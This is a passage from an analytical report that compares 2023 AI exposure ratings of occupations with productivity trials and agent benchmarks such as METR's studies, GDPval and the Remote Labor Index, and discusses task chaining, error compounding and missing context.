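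METR started a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that AI had by then become so popular that it undermined the experiment. Among the 10 programmers who had taken part before, AI reduced task time by an estimated 18%, with a plausible range from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. Among the 47 new recruits, the estimated reduction was 4%, with a range from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase.

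METR (2026) considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some programmers refused to join because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. A pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour also made refusing easier. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One described avoiding jobs that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. If that is accurate, the trial was missing the tasks that a rater would most confidently call exposed. Other participants worked on something else while an agent was running, which made it hard to measure how long a task took.

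Even if the average time saving of 18% were reliable, some of the tasks could still merit a high exposure rating. If all the tasks took equally long without AI, and AI halved the time for a third of them and made no difference to the rest, the average saving would be 17%. Each programmer did each task only once, either with AI or without, so the trial can't show which tasks AI sped up the most.

Tests of office work have found larger effects. Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, recruited more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, and had each work with one of 13 language models or without AI. Their tasks included revising a financial report, analyzing an experiment and evaluating vendor contracts, and experienced people in the same field graded the results. Participants earned $15 for each task that met a minimum standard, so faster workers earned more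 per minute. AI raised these earnings from $0.69 to $1.24 a minute, and the average grade from 3.32 to 3.91 out of 7.

If everyone had sped up equally, the rise in earnings would mean about 45% less time per task, close to the rubric's threshold. But the paper also reports that tasks took around 25 minutes without AI and averaged about 26 minutes across all participants, so the average time probably did not fall much. A few very fast workers could explain both results. Suppose two people each take 20 minutes without AI to do a task that pays $15, so they earn $0.75 a minute. With AI, one finishes in 5 minutes and the other takes 35. Their average time is still 20 minutes, but their average earnings rise to $1.71 a minute. The trial is therefore good evidence that AI made some people much faster, but weaker evidence that it halved the typical worker's time.

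The benefit also depended on the type of task. Merali found large gains for analysis and writing, but no clear gain for tasks that required several steps in other software, such as building a project timeline in a spreadsheet and emailing it. Participants had only a text chatbot, so this result is weak evidence about agents that can operate the software themselves. More powerful models produced better work on their own, but people who used them did not produce better work than people who used weaker models. If that pattern is general, rapid progress on performance tests could be much harder to see in the quality of AI-assisted work.

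The most recent trial let everyone use AI, which avoids the problem of programmers who won't work without it. In this pilot study, described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), each participant had eight working hours to make a program for training AI models run faster. The study randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the results that the others reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Giving everyone the same task also prevented participants from holding back the tasks best suited to AI.

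A gain of this size between two generations of AI suggests that a rating of how much time AI saves can go out of date within months. On the Remote Labor Index, Fable 5 failed more than four-fifths of the freelance projects, so a model can be a much faster assistant than its predecessor and still be unable to finish most jobs alone. But the pilot covers only one task, and it had no group working without AI, so it can't show how much time either model saves.

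### Few studies report a rating and a result for the same task

Mertens and colleagues tested only tasks that had passed GPT-4's screen. To learn whether the screen predicts success, they would also need to test tasks it rejected. Many of those are physical, but GPT-4 may have wrongly rejected others, and the researchers had no way to identify them. If models had also produced usable answers for 60% of the rejected tasks that can be put in writing, the rating would not have helped predict where AI succeeds.

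GPT-4 placed each task in one of five bands by predicted saving, but the paper breaks down its results by job family, task length and model, not by band. The researchers could use their existing data to check whether the models did better on tasks with a predicted saving of more than 75% than on those with 10% to 25%. A clear rise in performance from one band to the next would be the best evidence so far that exposure ratings are related to performance, while similar performance across the bands would be a reason to seriously doubt the ratings.

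The other tests have no such ratings to compare with their results. METR's first trial does compare predicted time savings with measured times, but only for 246 programming tasks and early-2025 tools.

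## How much of the disagreement comes from asking different questions?

Much of the disagreement comes from asking different questions. Exposure ratings concern a person working with AI, while most performance tests concern an agent working alone. The same task can therefore get the highest possible exposure rating and the lowest possible test score, and both can be correct. Some disagreements remain even when the ratings and tests address the same question.

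### A ten-hour report, measured both ways

Suppose a consultant takes ten hours to write a market report. With AI, the consultant gets a draft in a few minutes and spends five hours correcting figures, cutting weak sections and rewriting the conclusions. The finished report is as good as one written without AI, but no client would accept the AI's draft unedited.

The 2023 rubric rates this task as fully exposed because AI halves the time it takes at equal quality. In a test of unaided completion, AI scores zero on it. The test score doesn't reflect that the consultant can now write twice as many reports, and the rating doesn't show that each one still takes five hours of skilled work.

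Both measures also depend on a threshold, so each can miss large changes in what AI does for the consultant. The table leaves out the few minutes the AI takes and the time spent checking whether a draft is good enough.

| Editing that the drafts need | Time saved | Exposure label | Unaided completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours each | 40% | E0 | 0% |
| 5 hours each | 50% | E1 | 0% |
| 1 hour each | 90% | E1 | 0% |
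| None for 4 in 10, 1 hour for the rest | 94% | E1 | 40% |

When editing time falls from five hours to one, the consultant can write five times as many reports, but neither measure changes. In the last row, unaided completion rises from 0% to 40%, although the average time per report falls by only 24 minutes. A sudden rise in an automation rate can therefore make little difference to people who were already using AI and fixing its mistakes.

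### Six differences of definition

The report illustrates the first two differences in this table, which compares the 2023 ratings with the Remote Labor Index.

| What differs | 2023 exposure ratings | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Who does the work | A person using AI | An agent alone |
| What counts as success | Half the time or less, at equal quality | A delivery that a client would accept |
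| Which tools the AI has | Some that nobody had built | Those installed for the test |
| Which work | All the tasks in O*NET | 240 projects from 23 categories of freelance work |
| Which AI | A language model of early 2023 | Agents of 2025 and 2026 |
| What the judge sees | A general task statement | A specific brief, its files and the finished work |

The difference in tools explains much of why the headline figures are so high, since about two-thirds of the tasks that human raters counted as exposed depended on imagined software.

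An agent in a test can only use the programs it is given, which may suit the job badly. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the desktop in the Remote Labor Index's early rounds ran Linux, which does not support design programs such as Photoshop and Fusion 360, so agents had to use less capable alternatives such as GIMP and FreeCAD. Agents that worked through typed commands made videos by calling a separate model, Veo 3, so their scores also reflected that model's weaknesses, such as garbled text. A rater who imagined software designed for the job was rating a much better system than the one tested.

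The choice of which work to test matters just as much. GDPval's 220 published tasks cover 208 of the 1,470 tasks that O*NET lists for the test's occupations, or about 14%. The Remote Labor Index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. It leaves out content writing and related categories, which directly affects the comparison with exposure ratings. Mazeika and colleagues excluded them because AI could already do many of those projects, so they would show little about progress.

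Writers and authors have a beta of 82.5% in the human ratings, the second-highest of any occupation. So the index left out a field where good performance probably matched the high rating. Suppose the researchers had added 60 writing projects and the best agent of October 2025 had completed 36 of them. Its automation rate would have been 42 out of 300, or 14%, instead of 2.5%. The writing numbers are invented, but they show how much one reasonable decision about the sample can change the result.

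A general task statement also covers cases that vary widely in difficulty. If AI halves the time for six in ten of them, a rater can reasonably label the task E1, but a tester who happens to choose one of the other four will see the AI fail. The Remote Labor Index's apartment project would be a demanding case of almost any statement about preparing building plans. The client wanted three bathroom designs with at least three images of each, six furniture layouts, and, for the chosen layout, separate plans for lighting, electrical outlets, floor finishes and the position of the toilet. The original floor plan was in metric units, but the furniture layouts had to be in feet and inches.

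### GPT-5.2 scored 71% on one test and 2.5% on another

The results of two performance tests can differ as much as a test result and an exposure rating. According to Brand and Burnham, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, a later version of GPT-5, won or tied 71% of its comparisons with experts on GDPval at its highest reasoning setting. It completed 2.5% of projects on the Remote Labor Index, according to the Center for AI Safety. Both figures measure how often the model's work was at least as good as a professional's, so the gap of more than 68 points needs explaining.

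| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 44 occupations, mostly research and writing | 23 freelance categories, with a large share of design, video, audio and 3D work |
| Origin | Experts wrote tasks based on their own work | Mostly projects that freelancers had already completed |
| Usual output | Documents, spreadsheets and slides | Videos, images, 3D models, sound and interactive web pages |
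| Average time for a professional | About 7 hours | About 29 hours |
| Instructions | Complete, with no chance to ask questions | Complete, with no chance to ask questions |
| Standard | At least as good as the expert's work, compared blind | As good as the professional's work and acceptable to a client |

Somerstep and colleagues describe GDPval and the Remote Labor Index as in "staunch disagreement" and attribute this partly to the use of custom tasks. That description fits GDPval better than the Remote Labor Index, most of whose projects were real freelance jobs. The disagreement probably depends more on what the assignments asked for than on who wrote them.

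The pass standards do not explain why scores are so much higher on GDPval than on the Remote Labor Index. On GDPval, even a usable delivery loses if the expert's is better. Graders for the Remote Labor Index had to allow for flaws in the professional's work, so an agent could leave out something minor without penalty if the professional had left it out too. They also had to fail a delivery as soon as they found a flaw that made it unusable, but such a delivery would probably have lost on GDPval too.

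Incomplete instructions do not explain the disagreement either, because both tests supply all the necessary information at the start, and GDPval's graders considered 89% of its tasks well specified.

Task length doesn't seem to explain the gap, even though the freelance projects take about four times as long as GDPval's tasks. The Center for AI Safety found in July 2026 that agents did no worse on its longer projects. Mercor's *APEX-Agents*, a test of work in investment banking, consulting and corporate law, also suggests that length is a poor guide. Its tasks take an expert about two hours on average, yet the best score in February 2026 was 30%, compared with 74% on GDPval. Its developers had revised the tasks to make them harder for AI and mixed irrelevant files in with the relevant ones.

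That leaves the type of work and the files it involves as the most likely explanation. One GDPval task asks for a price quotation in a spreadsheet, and another for an email answering a question about a retirement savings plan. By contrast, one freelance project requires a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of their features, based on a few pictures. It took a professional 60 hours. Another requires an arrangement of "Singin' in the Rain" for a specific list of instruments, which took 30 hours. Even in 2025, agents had some success with the freelance projects that most resemble GDPval tasks, such as written reports.

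GDPval also includes film and video editors and audio and video technicians, so this explanation could be tested further. If agents score as badly on those occupations' tasks as on freelance video projects, the type of work is probably responsible. If they score much better, the cause is more likely the scaffold, the grading or the size of the projects.

The Remote Labor Index's emphasis on media also affects its comparison with exposure ratings. The 2023 rubric was mainly about text. Raters applying its label for image systems were supposed to assume that these systems could not take video as input or read exact measurements from a picture. The rubric did not mention systems that produce sound, video or 3D models. A rater who followed it closely would have had little reason to label the earbuds project E1.

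Some design work was rated as highly exposed, however. Human raters judged every task of web and digital interface designers to be exposed when they gave full credit for added software and images, and graphic designers' scores were among the most variable of any occupation. So for much of the work in the Remote Labor Index, the 2023 ratings predicted either no large time saving or one that depended on tools beyond a chatbot, and an agent's failure at such work in 2025 did not contradict them.

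### How the 2023 ratings have aged

Lund and colleagues used the Epoch Capabilities Index to chart how far AI has advanced since the 2023 ratings. One line on their chart follows the best available models over time. A second line stays flat at 126, GPT-4's score, and marks the publication dates of later studies that rely on the 2023 ratings. The first line ends about 26% above the second, and the gap grows with time, so the newer a study is, the more outdated its ratings were when it was published. The index has no natural zero, so the 26% doesn't measure how much more useful AI has become. Lund and colleagues also caution that greater capability does not translate directly into economic effects.

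Even GPT-4 may be too recent a starting point. Eloundou and colleagues asked raters to consider models like those available through ChatGPT, which at the time were from the GPT-3.5 family, although the researchers also drew on GPT-4 when judging what was possible.

The age of the ratings can't explain why agents did so badly in October 2025. Those agents were much more capable than the model the raters had in mind, so they should have done better on the same work, which makes the 2.5% result more surprising.

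By late 2026, some of the old ratings were probably too low. For example, redrawing an apartment from a scanned plan requires reading its measurements, which raters using the rubric had to assume AI could not do. The newer models that the Center for AI Safety tested in July 2026 produced visibly more accurate floor plans than their predecessors, though still not work that a client would accept. Claude Fable 5.2 has since completed 99 of the 240 freelance projects, none of which came from the excluded writing categories. Nobody has published 2023-style ratings for those projects, but some of the 99 would probably have been labeled E0 under the old rubric.

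Newer raters have revised the old scores in both directions. In the calibrated index by Mouchel and colleagues, 7.2% of occupations scored at least 0.05 higher than in 2023, while 64.9% scored at least 0.05 lower. Market research analysts rose from 0.50 to 0.89, and legal occupations as a group rose from 0.49 to 0.60. Healthcare practitioners and office workers had some of the largest drops.

AI did not become less capable between 2023 and 2026, so the drops in ratings must come from changes in the method, such as the new raters' doubts about imagined software. Not every 2023 rating is therefore a minimum that better models will eventually exceed. A rating can be out of date because AI has improved, or too high because the rater misunderstood the job, and a new model fixes only the first problem.

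### The disagreements that remain

Differences in definition can explain why 80% of workers had some exposed tasks while the best agent completed 2.5% of freelance projects. They can also explain how an occupation could have a high exposure rating even if agents completed none of its work unaided.

Asking different questions can't explain the disagreement when both sides answer the same question and one gets it wrong. METR's first trial with programmers is the clearest case. The programmers expected AI to save them time, but it slowed them down. Their predictions and METR's measurements covered the same work, people and tools, so the programmers misjudged AI's effect on their speed.

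GDPval gives a less certain example. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated that an expert would save only about 11% of their time by trying GPT-5 once, checking the result, and redoing the task from scratch if it was not good enough. The true saving is probably larger, because an expert could repair many of the failed drafts instead of discarding them. But if it is still well below 50%, labeling most of these tasks E1 for GPT-5 would be wrong under the rubric's definition.

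The real disagreement is therefore narrower than the headline figures suggest. It arises when raters expect current AI to halve the time a specific piece of work takes, but a person using AI with suitable tools still needs more than half the original time to get an acceptable result. This could happen because the steps of the work depend on one another, the task statement left out information the worker needs, or the AI's mistakes take a long time to find and correct.

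## What is lost when a job is split into separate tasks?

An occupation's exposure score is an average over its tasks, so it leaves out how those tasks depend on each other. In most jobs, one task uses the results of another, poor work on one can ruin the rest, and someone still has to do whatever AI can't. An occupation can therefore have a high score even if AI saves only a modest amount of time and an agent never finishes the whole job.

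### Nine-tenths of the hours

Suppose a job takes 100 hours, and AI halves the time for tasks that fill 90 of them. The worker now needs 45 hours for those tasks and 10 for the rest, or 55 in total. Nine-tenths of the work is exposed, but the saving on the whole job is 45%, just short of the 50% that the 2023 rubric requires of a single task. Even if AI did the 90 hours of work instantly, the other 10 hours would remain, so the worker's output could rise at most tenfold.

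An agent working alone does much worse. If it can't do the last 10 hours of work on a job, it doesn't complete the job, so it would score zero whether it attempted one such job or a hundred.

The effect on the worker depends on those 10 hours. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested in May 2026 that if AI automates 90% of a job, people will spend their days on the other 10% and get far more done. The economist Joshua Gans points out in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that there could instead be less work to do. Lawyers who no longer review routine documents might give clients better advice and attract more of them, or there might be less legal work and fewer lawyers. The same list of exposed tasks is compatible with either outcome.

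### Ten steps at 95%

Time is only part of the problem, because steps can also fail. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time, it completes a ten-step job correctly about 60% of the time (0.95^10) and a 20-step job about 36% of the time. This agent would look nearly ready to work alone if it were tested on separate steps, but a client would reject about two in five of its ten-step jobs.

The 60% figure assumes that errors are independent and that nobody repairs them. If all the errors fell on the same 5% of jobs instead, the agent would complete 95% of jobs. If no two errors fell on the same job, each step would spoil a different 5%, and the agent would complete only half.

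There is some evidence that errors cluster. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on software tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded on every attempt at about a third of the tasks, failed on every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its failures therefore depended mostly on the task rather than on chance. This evidence concerns whole tasks, not the steps within one, but if the steps of a difficult job share whatever makes it difficult, the agent will complete more than 60% of jobs overall and will keep failing the same ones however often it retries.

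The assumption that nobody repairs errors is often wrong too. If the agent or a colleague fixes half of the errors at each step, the success rate per step rises to 97.5% and the agent completes 78% of jobs. If they fix four out of five, it completes 90%. The critic agent in the Center for AI Safety's tests works on this principle.

But an error can be repaired only if someone notices it. When a program crashes, the fault is obvious. If an agent puts the library survey's two swapped questions under the wrong headings, the percentages still add up, the charts look normal and the text reads well. Later steps are unlikely to expose the mistake, so the pessimistic arithmetic is closer to the truth for errors like this.

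### Why the order of tasks matters

Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, built an economic model of work as a sequence of steps. A worker can do a step by hand, or have AI attempt it and check the result, repeating until the result is right. The worker can also let AI do several consecutive steps and check only the last one. They call this a chain, and its expected cost is simple to calculate:

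expected time for a chain = time to prompt and check the last step once ÷ the product of all the steps' success rates

Adding a step to a chain makes the chain more likely to fail but removes the need to check that step separately. One of their examples has three steps, with times in arbitrary units.

| Step | Time by hand | Time to prompt and check AI once | AI's success rate | Expected time with AI |
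|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

Taken separately, the first two steps are faster by hand and only the third is worth giving to AI, for a total time of 35.4. But if AI does all three in a chain, the expected time is 4 ÷ (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9), or 15.6. The chain fails about three times out of four, but four quick checks at the end still take less time than doing the first step by hand. Someone rating the steps one at a time would never recommend this chain, because AI usually gets the second step wrong and a person would do that step faster.

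The example makes two assumptions that favor AI. The first is that checking the last step reveals a mistake made in any earlier one, but the swapped questions show that it doesn't always. The second is that each new attempt has a fresh chance of success. GPT-5 failed a third of the tasks every time, and a worker following this plan would never stop checking its attempts at those tasks.

The order of the steps also matters. In another of the paper's examples, AI does two steps fairly well and two badly. If the good and bad steps alternate, no chain is worthwhile, so the worker does everything by hand and the job takes 28 units. If the two good steps are next to each other, AI does both with one check and the job takes about 24. An index that counts exposed tasks would give the two jobs the same score, because half of the steps in each are suitable for AI.

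To test the model on real occupations, Demirer and colleagues needed the order in which people do their tasks, which O*NET doesn't record. They had GPT-5-mini put each occupation's tasks in a plausible order, then compared the result with Anthropic's data on Claude use. Tasks that people use Claude for were adjacent more often than expected by chance. In the stricter comparisons, a task was about 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to show AI use if the task just before or after it did. That fits the idea of chains, although neighboring tasks may also share users who like AI.

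The model's most important prediction for exposure ratings is that, of two jobs with equally many exposed tasks, the one whose exposed tasks are more scattered will use AI less. The researchers found no clear sign of this across O*NET occupations, but they did find it in 525 groups of business processes, such as procurement and order management, for which practitioners had recorded the actual order of the steps. They argue that the effect shows up only where the order is known rather than guessed. That is reasonable, but the business data are also imperfect, because the researchers had to borrow each step's exposure and AI use from the most similar O*NET task, and only 4% of the steps ended up counted as done by AI.

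### When one weak task spoils the rest

Chains concern the cost of getting a job done, while *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) examines the quality of the result. It builds on a 1993 theory by the economist Michael Kremer, named after the O-ring, the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Imas explains in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* that if every step must go well for the product to have value, small differences in skill compound across the steps.

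In the O-ring account, the quality of the whole is the product of the qualities of its parts:

quality of the whole = quality of task 1 × quality of task 2 × … × quality of the last task

Suppose a consultant's report has two parts, analysis and writing, and the report's quality is the quality of one multiplied by the quality of the other. If the consultant does each at 0.8 out of 1, the report's quality is 0.64. Better writing adds more to the report when the analysis is better. Raising the writing to 0.9 adds 0.08, but it would add 0.095 if the analysis were at 0.95. If either part is at 0.3, the report can't score above 0.3.

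Gans and Goldfarb add that a worker has a fixed amount of time to divide among the tasks. If AI takes over the writing at the same quality of 0.8, the consultant can spend the whole week on the analysis. If that raises the analysis to 0.95, the report improves from 0.64 to 0.76. Even if AI wrote slightly worse than the consultant, at 0.7, the report would still improve to 0.67. A comparison of the writing alone would favor the consultant, even though using AI would make the report better.

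In Gans and Goldfarb's model, automating one task changes how worthwhile it is to automate the others, and firms may have to adopt several tools at once or none, even if AI improves smoothly. Workers' pay can also rise in the model under partial automation, because the tasks they keep become more valuable. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that when tasks depend on each other in this way, exposure indices, which add up tasks with linear formulas, will overstate how many workers AI displaces.

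That condition won't hold for every job. An office clerk who files invoices badly may still answer the phone well, and Gans expects displacement to be more direct in clerical work than in medicine or management. The O-ring result is best applied to jobs that produce one combined result, such as a diagnosis or a legal strategy. These include freelance projects, since the client judges the delivery as a whole.

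Raters may also have trouble with such jobs. When newer models applied the 2023 rubric, their ratings disagreed most for supervisors and for occupations that mix thinking with physical tasks. Lund and colleagues see this as early evidence that a list of tasks describes such jobs poorly. The rubric's vagueness about supervision could also explain some of the disagreement.

### Does AI fail more often on longer work?

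If long jobs differed from short ones only in having more steps, each with an independent chance of a fatal error, success rates would fall sharply as jobs got longer. An agent that completes 60% of one-hour, ten-step jobs would complete 0.6% of ten-hour, hundred-step jobs. Three datasets can be used to check this, and none shows a drop nearly that steep.

| | METR's software tasks | Mertens and colleagues | Remote Labor Index |
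|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Programming, machine learning, cybersecurity | Written answers to tasks from most occupations | Freelance projects, many in design and media |
| Who or what grades it | Mostly automatic tests | People with experience of the job | People judging as a client would |
| Success after a tenfold rise in human time | From 60% to about 34% | From 60% to about 53% | No fall, or a slight rise |

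METR times skilled people on each task, runs an agent on it several times, and fits a curve that predicts the agent's success from the human time. The agent's "time horizon," a widely quoted measure of progress, is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. It measures task difficulty, not how long the agent can work. The 34% in the table comes from the slope that Mertens and colleagues report for METR's data.

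Other researchers have confirmed the general pattern but found it uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed 228 of METR's tasks and found that tasks taking a person 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes, but that difficulty rose steadily with length after that. Extending an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short but would hardly change how fast they double.

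In the MIT study of written answers to O*NET tasks, the relation between task length and success was much weaker. The success rate fell by about 6.6 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the time a person would need. The drop was largest in personal care and service, at nearly 10 points. Length made no detectable difference in about half of the job families, including legal work and repair.

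Success rates fall only slowly as tasks get longer, so a small difference in success rate corresponds to a large difference in task length. The leading models of mid-2025 succeeded on just over 70% of tasks that take a person an hour and a half, but they would reach 80% only on tasks of about five minutes or less. Mertens and colleagues estimate that the length of task AI can do at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, even though success rates rose by only 8 to 10 percentage points a year. They prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates, which is surely the better measure when the curve is this flat.

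On the Remote Labor Index, longer projects were no harder for agents, so the Center for AI Safety decided against reporting time horizons. But the data are limited, since Fable 5 completed only 38 of the 240 projects. If the projects were split by length into four groups of 60, a decline as shallow as the MIT study's would mean about two fewer completed projects per group, which would be impossible to see. A decline as steep as METR's would mean about six fewer, which is more noticeable. The freelance results therefore conflict with METR's much more than with the MIT study's.

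### Why the three results differ

Mertens and colleagues tested several explanations for the gap between their results and METR's. METR's set includes tasks that take only seconds, which AI nearly always gets right, but leaving out the shortest ones barely changed the slope. Errors in the graders' time estimates would flatten the curve, but the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference. Mixing strong and weak models did not cause the flat curve either, since most models' individual curves were also flat.

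They think the type of task matters more. Time horizons do depend on the subject. In Epoch AI's example of chess, the same method would have given computers of the early 1990s horizons of hours or days. But subject alone can't explain this gap, because in the MIT study's own computer and mathematical tasks, a tenfold increase in length came with a drop of only about 7 points, almost the same as in the study as a whole.

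The form of the work is a more plausible explanation. An agent on a long METR task has to produce software that runs, and a single bug can make it fail an automatic test. In the MIT study, the 700-word limit meant that a model could get little more wrong on a long job than on a short one, and a reader can miss an error that a test would catch. Stricter human graders would probably have lowered the scores, since METR found that agents did substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. It is unknown whether stricter grading would also have made the slope steeper.

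How much a task's steps depend on one another probably matters too, and METR considers this when choosing tasks. It doesn't count a thousand one-hour math problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. O*NET didn't screen its tasks this way, and some long ones may consist of many short, separate pieces.

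Mertens and colleagues put this idea into a formula. In their model, a task contains a number of linked steps, and the AI succeeds if it completes them all before making a fatal mistake. The slope of the success curve then equals how fast the number of linked steps grows with task length, divided by how much the number of steps the AI can complete before a fatal mistake varies between attempts. A flat curve could therefore mean that long tasks have few additional linked steps or that the AI's performance is erratic for other reasons, and researchers can't distinguish between these explanations from the slope alone.

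For the freelance projects, the main reason is probably that they mix different kinds of work. Longer animations might still be harder than shorter ones, but a comparison across animation, music and programming would hide that pattern.

METR's newest tasks suggest that task length is becoming less useful even for research on AI. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November 2026. The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of them, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models continued to improve rapidly where software can check the answer, so the need for judgment seems to hold them back at least as much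 as the number of hours a task takes.

### Today's jobs are not fixed

Defenders of task ratings can fairly reply to much of this that employers can reorganize work around what AI does well, so the way tasks fit together today is not a permanent obstacle. Gans, whose O-ring model is one of the main criticisms of exposure indices, still considers tasks the right place to start, because ratings show where to look for change.

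The library could reorganize its work on the fact sheet in an afternoon. An analyst would first sort out the swapped questions and decide which comparisons the 61 young respondents can support. AI would then make the tables, charts and text in one run, and the analyst would check the result once. Putting the work that needs judgment first and keeping the steps suited to AI together is a better arrangement under Demirer and colleagues' model.

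Larger changes would group tasks into different jobs. Gans describes a radiologist who reads images and consults with physicians. If AI reads the images, a hospital could add oversight of the AI to the radiologist's job, or hire a specialist for that and leave the radiologist to consult. In Demirer and colleagues' long-run model, a broad job is expensive because the employer pays for all of the worker's skills all of the time. For example, a professor earns a professor's wage even while wiping the board. Narrow jobs avoid this expense but require people to hand work over and explain it, which takes time. AI can reduce both the expense of broad jobs and the time spent on handovers, so the model doesn't predict whether jobs will become broader or narrower.

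The same reply applies to performance tests, because a freelance project is sized so that one person can sell it to one client. A jewelry firm could split the engagement ring project, giving an agent the basic model and a designer the prongs. A low automation rate can therefore understate how much of the work AI would do in a firm organized around it.

Reorganization has limits, since nobody can present findings before analyzing the data. It also mostly hasn't happened yet. Employers have not had enough time to redraw jobs, so Demirer and colleagues tested their model only on jobs as they exist now. Their theory suggests that reorganization may come in jumps. In an example with one easy step and one hard one, the firm uses no AI until AI gets the easy step right half the time. It then hands over only that step, and further improvements in AI save less and less time. When AI reaches about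 92% on the easy step and 40% on the hard one, handing over both in a chain becomes worthwhile, and the savings accelerate again. Nobody could find that point from an average of task ratings, because the average includes neither the order of the steps nor how often AI gets each one right.

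## How much depends on context that a test supplies or leaves out?

An agent's score can depend heavily on how much context a test supplies, but supplying more does not turn most failures into successes. *WorkWorlds* (Hua and Lian, 2026) found that agents met 76.7% of the grading criteria when an expert had picked out the relevant files, and 68.0% when they had to search everything an employee could see. *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) tested programming agents in a simulated company. Giving two of the models every requirement at the start raised the share of tests their code passed by about 16 percentage points, but the models completed no more assignments.

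Context here means whatever a worker knows or has access to that the instruction does not mention, such as files, house style, earlier decisions, whom to ask, the right systems, and unwritten standards. An analyst who has worked at the county library for three years may need only the message "Same fact sheet as last year, please." The analyst knows where the codebook is, that two questions swapped places during the fieldwork, and that the director dislikes percentages based on fewer than 100 people. An agent given only the same message and the spreadsheet does not know any of this.

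A rater who reads one O*NET sentence tends to imagine an analyst who already has the context. The 2023 rubric makes this more likely because raters consider a worker of average skill who uses AI, and that worker would know the context. Raters gave lower scores when researchers supplied facts about the occupation and evidence about AI, although a stricter labeling rule may explain some of the drop.

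### Shorter requests in GDPval

GDPval normally gives the model everything it needs. To test the effect of leaving out context, Patwardhan and colleagues shortened the requests to an average of 42% of their original length. The short versions no longer explained where to find particular data in the reference files, how to approach the problem, or exactly how to format the result. Experts graded GPT-5's work on these versions as before. GPT-5 did worse, and the researchers report that it struggled to work out the missing context.

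The experiment removed two kinds of help at once. GPT-5 could still have found the data by searching the reference files more thoroughly, but it could only guess at formatting preferences that nobody had recorded. The lower score could reflect poor searching, missing information, or both. The comparison with the experts was also uneven, because they had based the tasks on their own jobs and knew what the requester wanted without being reminded. The researchers used an earlier version of the task set, so the results can't be compared with GPT-5's 39.0% on the published one.

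### Nine files or 775

Hua and Lian's experiment isolates the search for information. They reconstructed a pharmaceutical company from a real company's donated records. Two experts with over ten years in the industry then wrote eight tasks based on events at that company, including auditing a change of supplier and assessing a product's shelf life.

In half of the 192 runs, the agent could open every file available to an employee in that position, which was 775 files for some positions. In the other half, it received only the files one of the experts had picked, typically about nine. The task, grading criteria and computing budget stayed the same. The agents ran on Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

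| | Files picked by an expert | Everything the employee can see |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria met | 76.7% | 68.0% |
| Criteria for which the agent read the necessary evidence | 90.4% | 72.8% |
| Criteria met when it had read that evidence | 82.7% | 84.2% |
| Files and records read per run | 15.2 | 28.6 |

Agents missed the right material more often when they had the full set of files, but they did equally well in both conditions once they had read it, so the extra files did not seem to confuse them. With the full set, agents met 84.2% of criteria when they had read the evidence and about 23% when they had not. If they had found the evidence as often as they did with the experts' files, they would have met about 78% of criteria (0.904 × 84.2% + 0.096 × 23%), which would have closed the gap.

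The estimate is rough because it comes from eight tasks at one company. The true difference between the conditions could plausibly be anywhere from one to 16 points. The percentages also measure criteria met rather than jobs finished.

An expert's selection of files can also make a task harder. On one task, agents scored 13 points lower with the experts' files, even though they found the listed evidence equally often. Hua and Lian suspect that the experts had left out related records that agents needed to understand that evidence. Switching from one expert's selection to the other's changed the score on the same task by 6.6 points on average, so part of a test score depends on which expert chose the files.

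Giving models the files also hides some of the difference between them. Grok 4.6 trailed Opus 5 by 14.2 points when both had to search for the files, but by 7.7 points when both were given the experts' files. The larger gap would be more relevant to an employer whose shared drive looks like the pharmaceutical company's.

### Code that passes the tests but not the review

Unwritten standards are harder to add to a test than files are. Software offers some of the best evidence on such standards, because a project's automatic tests check what code does, while its maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, also care about how the code is written.

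METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. Its code passed the projects' tests 38% of the time, but none of the 15 submissions METR reviewed by hand was ready to merge into the project without changes. Four of the 15 had passed every test, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own and three had faulty documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a submission that had passed, while the original tasks took the maintainers 1.3 hours on average.

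The agent did not consistently meet the two projects' standards, even though it could have looked them up or inferred them from the existing code. Both projects are well documented and hold their discussions in public, and METR judged that the tasks required no private information.

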